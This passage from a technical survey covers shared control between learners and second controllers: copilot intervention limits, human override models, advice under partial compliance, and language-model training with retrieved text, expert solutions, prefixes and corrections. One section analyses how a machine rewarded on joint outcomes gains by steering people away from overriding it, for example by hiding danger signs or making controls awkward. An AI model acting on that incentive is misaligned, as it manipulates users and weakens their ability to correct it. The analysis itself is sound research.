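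- The *budget* method allows at most b interventions per episode. The copilot's observation includes how many are left, so it can learn to save them for emergencies.
- The *penalty* method subtracts λ from the reward for every intervention.
- The *penalty-adapting* method adjusts λ during training to aim for a chosen intervention rate.

If the chosen rate is 10 per cent, each intervention raises λ nine times as much as each step without one lowers it, so the increases and decreases cancel out when the copilot intervenes on one step in ten.

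The third method tended to intervene often whatever rate the researchers chose, even 0. Tan and colleagues conclude that it doesn't suit users who want very little help. They suggest that a user who sets the rate to 0.1 wants to lose control no more than 10 per cent of the time, but their results indicate that the copilot may intervene more often than that.

The penalty method did best, beating Reddy and colleagues' method in almost every comparison. In Super Mario Bros., it came close to the best possible score while intervening on 21 per cent of steps. However, the penalty has to suit the rewards of each task. In Lunar Lander, the budget method did about as well as Reddy and colleagues' method with three simulated pilots, but very badly with the laggy pilot, whose long episodes used up the budget.

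All these pilots were computer programs. Tan and colleagues use the number of interventions as a proxy for user satisfaction. This is reasonable, but their experiments didn't test it. One well-timed intervention might annoy a person less than several small ones, or more if it surprised them.

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) also tries to preserve the person's control, by choosing at each step between their action and a copilot's. The copilot learns from expert demonstrations with all information about the goal removed.

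### When the person and the machine expect different things

A person may override a machine because the two disagree about how the world works. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine and a person who want the same thing but have different models of what their actions will do. The machine, whose model is correct, commits to a policy, and the person then responds in the way that looks best under their own mistaken model.

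For example, a car can take a fast road or a slow one, and the driver can override it and drive an alternative route.

| Choice | True value | Value the driver expects |
|---|---|---|
| Car takes the fast road | 10 | 4 |
| Car takes the slow road | 8 | 7 |
| Driver overrides | 5 | 5 |

The driver overestimates the danger of the fast road. If the car plans as though the driver shared its model, it chooses that road, the driver overrides it, and the resulting value is 5. If it plans with the driver's actual beliefs, it takes the slow road and gets 8. The best joint choice, worth 10, is possible only if the driver's beliefs change.

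Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the three values always come in this order, although some may be equal. They also limit the loss from wrongly assuming that the person shares the machine's model. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss compared with the best joint policy is at most

2D/(1 − γ)²

where D is the largest total difference between the two models' predictions for any state and pair of actions. If D is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. If γ is 0.99, the formula gives 200 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees nothing. Small disagreements can have large effects over a long task.

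In two constructed problems, finding food and shelter and driving a car, the method greatly increased the return. But finding the best policy to commit to is computationally hard in general, and that policy may depend on the whole history. The method also assumes that the person knows the machine's policy and responds perfectly to it, given their beliefs. The researchers defend this assumption as the end point of adaptation, so it doesn't cover the period when the person is still getting used to the machine.

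The machine may not need to know exactly what the person believes. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), a related preprint, reports experiments in which a machine could still help despite inaccurate beliefs about the person's model. In simulations in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an adviser that inferred a person's biases and allowed for them did better than one that did not.

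### Advice that people follow only sometimes

If a machine can only advise, the person is the gate, and the best policy to carry out may be the wrong one to recommend. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, assume that a person follows the advice with probability θ at each decision and otherwise follows an existing habit:

executed policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × habit

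One of their examples can describe a doctor choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. The new treatment has a small early benefit but needs an unfamiliar follow-up. If the doctor follows the usual routine at that point, the patient does badly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.5, the returns are:

- 0.5 for the familiar treatment
- 0.55 for the new treatment with the right follow-up
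- −0.45 for the new treatment with the usual follow-up

A program that assumes perfect compliance recommends the new treatment. If the doctor follows each piece of advice half the time, half the patients get the familiar treatment, a quarter get the new treatment with the right follow-up, and a quarter get it with the wrong follow-up. The average return is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.55 − 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.275, much worse than if the program had given no advice.

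| Advice followed | Average return |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 |
| 50% of the time | 0.275 |
| 90% of the time | 0.455 |
| 95% of the time | 0.5 |
| Always | 0.55 |

The program should recommend the new treatment only if the doctor follows its advice more than 95 per cent of the time. (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a separate formula for this threshold that works out at 90 per cent, but their formula for the return gives 95.)

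Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where advice that ignores imperfect compliance leads to arbitrarily worse results than the person's existing habit. The program should instead optimise for the induced environment, where ordinary planning methods can find the best advice. That advice is never worse than giving none, because the program can always recommend the habit.

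In one simulation of a machine that wears out, the operator's habit was never to repair it. Giving advice without accounting for how often the operator would follow it reduced the return by up to 13 per cent when the operator seldom did, but made no difference when the operator followed it at least 88 per cent of the time. When the operator had a more sensible habit, the largest loss was 4 per cent.

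The same advice stays optimal if the person chooses the worst moments to ignore it, as long as they give it a weight of at least θ in every decision. But θ and the person's habit must be known, and they must not change in response to the advice. A doctor who sees several patients do badly on the new treatment may stop following the program's advice altogether.

### How people respond to machines

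There is much less evidence about real people than there is theory. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarise several studies of workers who receive advice from algorithms, and the table lists these with the other findings and expectations about how people react.

| Response | Basis |
|---|---|
| Merchants overrode a decision tool 71 per cent of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8 per cent | Field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha |
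| Warehouse workers rejected 19 per cent fewer recommendations after Alibaba changed the advice they were most likely to reject, and packing time fell by 4.5 per cent | Field study by Sun and colleagues |
| Drone pilots with a copilot turned the camera first, then left the flying to the copilot | Reddy and colleagues' test with four people |
| A rational person may never learn how accurate a machine is and may keep overruling it | Theory by de Véricourt and Gurkan |
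| Drivers change their behaviour until they are used to an autopilot | Expectation of Radanovic and colleagues |
| Drivers wrongly override an autopilot because they give too much weight to rare events | Expectation of Dimitrakakis and colleagues |

The merchants' overrides increased profitability for products with growing sales, where the merchants probably knew things that were missing from the tool's historical data, and reduced it for products in decline. A machine designed to prevent all overrides would lose this knowledge.

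De Véricourt and Gurkan's result comes from the same kind of missing data that misleads a learner. Suppose a doctor learns whether a patient is ill only by ordering a biopsy. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor refuses, nobody finds out who was right, so the doctor doesn't get the evidence that could correct their distrust of the machine.

The drone pilots' behaviour is the most direct evidence that help changes how people control a machine. They gave commands at a steady rate throughout the flight when they had no copilot, but left the landing to the copilot when they had one. This was sensible because the copilot was better at landing, but a pilot who always leaves it to the copilot gets little practice. The study was too short to measure any loss of skill or attention. In Lunar Lander, a pilot and copilot together switched between actions faster than a pilot alone, which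 helped to steady the craft, but this doesn't show that the people themselves became faster.

### When the machine gains by influencing the person

A machine rewarded for the joint result has an incentive to influence the person whenever doing so would increase the reward. Suppose the machine succeeds on 95 per cent of tasks when the person leaves it alone and on 80 per cent when the person overrides it, and that overrides are no more common on hard tasks than on easy ones. If the person overrides it on 40 per cent of tasks, the team succeeds on 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89 per cent. Reducing overrides to 10 per cent would raise this to 93.5 per cent.

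The machine gains the same 4.5 points whether it reduces overrides by driving more predictably, hiding signs of danger or making the controls awkward to use. If the reward also leaves out something the person was protecting, such as a passenger's comfort, the machine could gain by influencing the person even when the overrides were right. Langlois and Everitt described this incentive for learners that respond to overrides. The incentive follows from the objective, but the studies with people described here did not test whether machines learn to act on it.

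The machine can learn to influence someone only if its training includes the person's reactions. In Tan and colleagues' model, the pilot's next command depends only on the new state of the craft, so the copilot can change the pilot's commands by moving the craft but can't win or lose the pilot's trust. A copilot that trains for months with the same person would have more ways to influence them. In Dimitrakakis and colleagues' method, the machine deliberately influences the person to work around their mistaken beliefs, which helps only if the machine's model is the correct one.

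Several objectives limit how much the machine interferes. Reddy and colleagues keep its actions close to the person's, and Tan and colleagues penalise interventions or limit their number. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), an assistant for people with biased beliefs receives the task reward minus a penalty for each intervention. Tan and colleagues also describe work by Bragg and Brunskill that aims to improve the person's future performance, which gives the machine an incentive to let them practise.

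A penalty on interventions limits how much the machine directly intervenes, but the machine still has an incentive to influence the person. Suppose each intervention reduces the copilot's reward by 1, and a cautious pilot needs five per flight while a bold one needs ten. If the task reward stays the same, the copilot gains 5 per flight by making a bold pilot cautious. It could do so by teaching the pilot to fly well or by making the craft feel harder to control.

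Designers could instead calculate the value of each action as if the person would go on responding as they did before training, much as Safe Sarsa values the next state as if nobody would interrupt. The machine would then have no incentive to change the person's habits, but it would also have no incentive to earn trust that it deserved. Its predictions would become less accurate as the person changed anyway.

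## Language models trained on text that others partly wrote

A language model that uses tools or talks with people also shares control of its trajectory. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word). Users write some of the tokens, and search engines and other programs supply others. Some training methods also let a stronger model write part of the answer. Every token becomes part of the state for all later tokens, regardless of who or what produced it.

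### Which tokens the model trains on

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to answer questions with a search engine. When the model writes a query between two markers, the system pauses it, searches Wikipedia, inserts the top three passages into the text and lets the model continue. The model receives a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

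In one example, the question asks where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born.

| Text | Who wrote it | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The dataset | 0 |
| A plan to identify the singer, and a query about the perfume | Model | 1 |
| A passage naming Britney Spears | Search engine | 0 |
| A query about Spears's birthplace | Model | 1 |
| A passage naming McComb, Mississippi | Search engine | 0 |
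| A query about where McComb is | Model | 1 |
| A passage about the city | Search engine | 0 |
| The final answer, McComb, Mississippi | Model | 1 |

Setting the weight of outside tokens to 0 is called *loss masking*. The model still reads the masked passages, and its queries still get credit for the reward that follows. This matches the policy gradient derived earlier, where the second controller's steps add no terms of their own. Without the mask, a correct answer would make the model more likely to write the retrieved Wikipedia passages itself, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to. The effect could be large, because the settings allowed up to 500 tokens for a response and another 500 for retrieved text.

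A token's weight should depend on who wrote it, not on where its information came from. *R-Search* (2025) masks retrieved documents but trains on the evidence that the model writes out after reading them. Conversely, if Jin and colleagues' model produces neither a query nor an answer, the system inserts a first-person statement that the action was wrong and that the model will think again. This reads like the model's own reasoning, but the system wrote it, so by the same argument it should have a weight of 0.

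*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends building the mask as the transcript grows and having the program check that the mask and the text are the same length.

Two experiments measured the effect of masking. In the second, *ZeroSearch* (2025) trained a model with a simulated search engine. The scores are averages over seven sets of questions.

| Experiment | Model size | With masking | Without masking |
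|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | 30.3% | 26.2% |
| *ZeroSearch* | 3 billion parameters | 36.1% | 34.5% |

Masking raised the average every time, but by very different amounts. Jin and colleagues' smaller model did slightly better without masking on two of the seven sets.

### When every attempt fails

A search engine supplies facts that the model lacks. Designers also insert outside text because the model may never solve a hard problem by itself, and so never earn a reward to learn from.

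A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. In its simplest form, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 7/8 and each failure has an advantage of −1/8. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model doesn't change. With a success rate of one in a thousand, all eight attempts fail in more than 99 per cent of groups.

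Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that, given 32 attempts at each problem, a 4-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half the problems in a standard maths collection even once. Making its choices more random didn't help. After training on 256 hard problems, the model solved them 13.6 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 easier problems to the training reduced this to 2.2 per cent, because the model improved on what it could already do and progressed more slowly on the rest.

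### Adding an expert's whole solution

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that replaces one of the eight attempts with a correct solution by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. If the other seven attempts fail, DeepSeek-R1's solution has an advantage of 7/8. If four of them succeed, its advantage is 3/8, and if all seven succeed, it is 0. The model therefore imitates DeepSeek-R1 less as it improves.

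Unlike Jin and colleagues, Yan and colleagues train on the tokens that the model being trained didn't write. In the importance weights, they set the expert's probability of each token to 1, partly because the expert and the model being trained may split words into tokens differently. This value would be correct only if the expert always wrote exactly that solution.

The weight on each expert token is then the model's probability π of writing it. Unfamiliar tokens get very little weight, although they are the ones the model most needs to learn. Yan and colleagues therefore change the weight to 0.1π/(π + 0.1)².

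| Model's probability of the expert's token | Original weight | Changed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.09 |

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with LUFFY averaged 50.1 per cent on six maths tests, compared with 45.5 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. A model that first copied the expert's solutions and then trained by reinforcement learning scored 48.2 per cent. On a hard set of training problems, another model ended up with no reward under ordinary reinforcement learning, but its reward rose steadily under LUFFY.

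LUFFY's advantage over copying first and then applying RL is in doubt. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that software bugs affected the copying stage in LUFFY's comparison, and according to its title, copying first works better. Qu and colleagues also could not get LUFFY to train stably on their hard problems with human-written solutions.

### Letting the model finish a solution

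Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, gives the model only the beginning of a human-written solution and asks it to continue. For each problem, they look for the shortest beginning that lets the model succeed at least once before training. The model never trains on the human's words. Half of its hard training problems come with this help.

They then tested the trained models on the hard problems without help:

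| Training | Success per attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Copying whole human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier problems | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier problems with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% |

The models trained on these problems. On a maths contest outside the training set, POPE raised success from 37.0 to 40.5 per cent when the training included the 1,000 easier problems.

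Qu and colleagues explain the transfer in two stages. The model first learns, with help, how to finish from a promising point. When it later works without help, it only has to reach such a point, which is much easier than finding a whole solution. The models also tend to go back over earlier steps, so in helped attempts they practise reasoning close to the start of the problem.

To test this explanation, the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer to the human's part. The model then did better on problems with help and worse on problems without it. This small change in the instructions was enough to make the model learn the task with the helper at the expense of the task without one.

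Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, prove that this conflict need not arise. Their method, PrefixRL, also combines problems with and without the beginning of a solution. Suppose that every beginning comes from a correct solution, and that the model could learn a policy that always writes those solutions. That policy would earn the highest possible reward on both kinds of problem, so any policy with the highest combined reward must also do as well as possible on problems given without a beginning.

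The theorem applies only to the best policy, which may differ from the one that training reaches. In experiments, PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the compute of its strongest competitor, which trained the model to copy solutions before reinforcement learning. This comparison includes the compute used to generate the solutions, which came from the model's own rare successes.

Setlur and colleagues also trained a model only on problems with help, and it still improved without help. This would be impossible for a learner with a separate table entry for each state, because training would never update the earlier states. A neural network can generalise backwards to them, although this took longer when the model had seen only the last parts of solutions. The model also departed from what it read. On one problem, over half the beginnings mentioned a theorem, which the model initially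 used about 90 per cent of the time. During training it gradually abandoned that theorem for another approach that it had used less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Short corrections while the model writes

The closest equivalent to a driver briefly taking the wheel is MInTRL, short for Minimal Intervention Reinforcement Learning, which Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MINTRL*, published in September 2026. On maths problems it works as follows:

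1. The model writes a chunk of up to 512 tokens.
2. A second model, the judge, reads the chunk and either accepts it or identifies the first wrong step.
3. If a step is wrong, the system deletes it and everything after it. The second model then writes up to 64 tokens from that point.
4. The first model continues. The judge can review each response up to four times, so it sees only about the first 2,000 tokens of a response that may be eight times as long.
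5. The system marks the final answer right or wrong. For each problem, it collects eight responses with this help and eight without.
6. The model trains on all sixteen responses.

After 200 updates, the designers switch off the help, and the model trains by ordinary GRPO for another 300.

Let y be a whole response to problem x, r its reward and V the average reward of the eight responses without help. Let π_t be the model before the update and π_w the model during it. The update reduces

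[β log(π_w(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − (r − V)]²

where β is 0.001. If one response in eight succeeds without help, V is 0.125. A correct response then has a target of 0.875, so the model becomes more likely to write it, and a wrong one has a target of −0.125. This *regression* doesn't need the probability that the second model would write each correction, so it avoids unstable importance weights. But it doesn't mask the corrections. When the update begins, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the first step is the same as a policy-gradient step that treats every token as the model's own.

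In the version that usually did better, Chen and colleagues change the formula by replacing the logarithm of the old model's probability for each correction token with a constant. For maths the constant is −0.2, which is equivalent to assuming that the old model gave each of these tokens a probability of 82 per cent.

By the formula, this can reward imitation even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a response contains 128 correction tokens whose log-probabilities under the model average −2. The first term in the brackets then starts at 0.001 × 128 × (−2 + 0.2) = −0.23 instead of 0. This is below the target of −0.125 for a wrong answer, so the update makes the failed response more likely.

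### Results and the right amount of help

Chen and colleagues trained two small models and tested them without help. The table gives average scores at the end of training, using the version with the constant. MENTOR is an earlier method that mixes an expert's token probabilities with the learner's.

| Training | Maths, 1.7 billion parameters | Maths, 4 billion | Code, 1.7 billion | Code, 4 billion |
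|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17.7% | 52.4% | 47.0% | 65.8% |
| Copying an expert, then GRPO | 25.2% | 50.6% | 58.8% | 70.8% |
| MENTOR | 23.9% | 55.2% | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| MInTRL | 35.5% | 55.7% | 62.0% | 72.5% |

The smaller model gained the most. With the larger one, MInTRL beat MENTOR by less than one percentage point, but its phase with help took 11 hours on maths instead of 29. Without the constant, the larger model scored only 47.9 per cent on maths, worse than GRPO.

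Performance was best when the second model wrote about 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens. With much more than that, the model being trained did worse than with no help. Chen and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between finding solutions and being able to learn from them. If a solution depends on two tokens, each of which the model would write 1 per cent of the time, supplying both makes the model 10,000 times more likely to reach it. But as corrections add up, they lead to text that the model would almost never write, and it learns little from such text.

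A stronger helper did not always improve results. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced the original helper, the smaller model's code score fell from 62.0 to 53.0 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the new helper's corrections were less like what the learner would have written.

The helper can also be a copy of the learner's original model that is given a private plan for solving the problem. In a test of this setup, the version without the constant scored 52.3 per cent on maths, compared with 47.3 per cent for GRPO. The learner can therefore benefit from a helper that has better information but is no more capable.

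Corrections can also be wrong. In one example, the learner fixed its own sign error and correctly found that a derivative was −1. The judge rejected the fix, the second model wrote the wrong sign, and the learner continued from there and answered 1. Such a response gets no reward, but the mistaken correction wastes a good attempt.

### When the help is gone

Early in MInTRL's training, responses with help earned clearly more reward than those without. The gap then shrank towards zero, which suggests the model had learned to do without most of the help.

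Other methods show that help can also hinder a model. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) compared a model that was always given a full worked solution during training with one that was given it only after failing.

| Help during training | Test score without a hint | Test score with a scrambled hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 33.6 | 20.4 |
| Only after failure | 38.4 | 25.5 |

The model that always had help did slightly better than the other model when it received correct hints in the test, but worse without them. A scrambled hint lowered each model's score by about 13 points, so although the other model was better overall, these scores don't support the paper's conclusion that it resists bad hints better.

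Models can train with hints without becoming dependent on them. In *QuestA* (2025), a model trained with partial solutions as hints averaged 63.3 per cent when tested without them, compared with 60.4 per cent for one trained without hints. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) withdrew hints gradually and found that misleading hints lowered scores on one maths contest by at most 3.9 points.

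*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a way to estimate dependence during training. For each correct response written with a hint, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the response is with the hint than without it. The average, ρ, is the model's *hint reliance*. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two success rates plus a KL divergence, which is never negative. Therefore

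success without the hint ≥ success with the hint × e^(−ρ)

If the model succeeds 60 per cent of the time with a hint, it must succeed without one at least 22 per cent of the time when ρ is 1, and at least 3 per cent of the time when ρ is 3.

### Applying the earlier theory

The conditions for treating a second controller as part of the environment also apply to text. A search engine with a fixed collection of documents meets the first three and usually remains available after training. MInTRL's helper is a fixed model that responds to the text it can see, but it is removed before training ends. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hints only when all of a model's attempts at a problem earn the same reward, so whether help appears depends on the model's overall success rate, not just on the text so far. *Learning to Hint* trains the model that writes hints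 alongside the model that uses them, so neither has a fixed environment.

Unlike most robot takeover methods, MInTRL deletes the rejected step from its record, so the model neither gets credit for a mistake that the helper repaired nor learns directly that it was a mistake. The model learns what its mistakes lead to only from the responses it writes without help. According to the earlier policy-gradient analysis, rejected proposals must stay in the log when the gate depends on them, so MInTRL does not compute the gradient for the task with the helper present.

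A model trained with masking still adapts to a second controller, because the model's own words get credit for the results of the other's reply. Suppose a model can either guess what a user wants or ask first. Its guesses are right 60 per cent of the time, and the user successfully corrects 90 per cent of the wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 96 per cent of the time. If asking succeeds 94 per cent of the time, a model trained on the final result should learn to guess. With users who correct only half of the wrong guesses, guessing succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the model should have learned to ask.

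*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) comes close to testing this kind of adaptation. Its models received written procedures for solving problems, some useful and some misleading. Supervised training taught them to override bad procedures, but also made them use good ones less. Reinforcement learning on final answers then restored much of the benefit of good guidance. On a set of maths contest problems, the effect of good procedures rose from −3.3 to +6.7 points, while the model remained harder to mislead than before any training. The models also coped better when guidance that had been useful became misleading. The theory predicts this if following good guidance earns more reward and following bad guidance earns less.

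Jin and colleagues may have seen the same effect with search results. A model that received three passages per search averaged 43.1 per cent, while one that received five averaged 40.0 per cent. The five-passage model learned faster at first, but its reward later declined. They suggest that it may have learned from irrelevant passages to rely less on what it retrieved, though the extra passages could also have confused it directly.

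A written procedure or a search engine doesn't react to how the model uses it, but a user might. A user who has corrected the same kind of guess many times may stop checking. The model's estimate of the reward for guessing would then be out of date, as happened with the car whose driver came to trust it.
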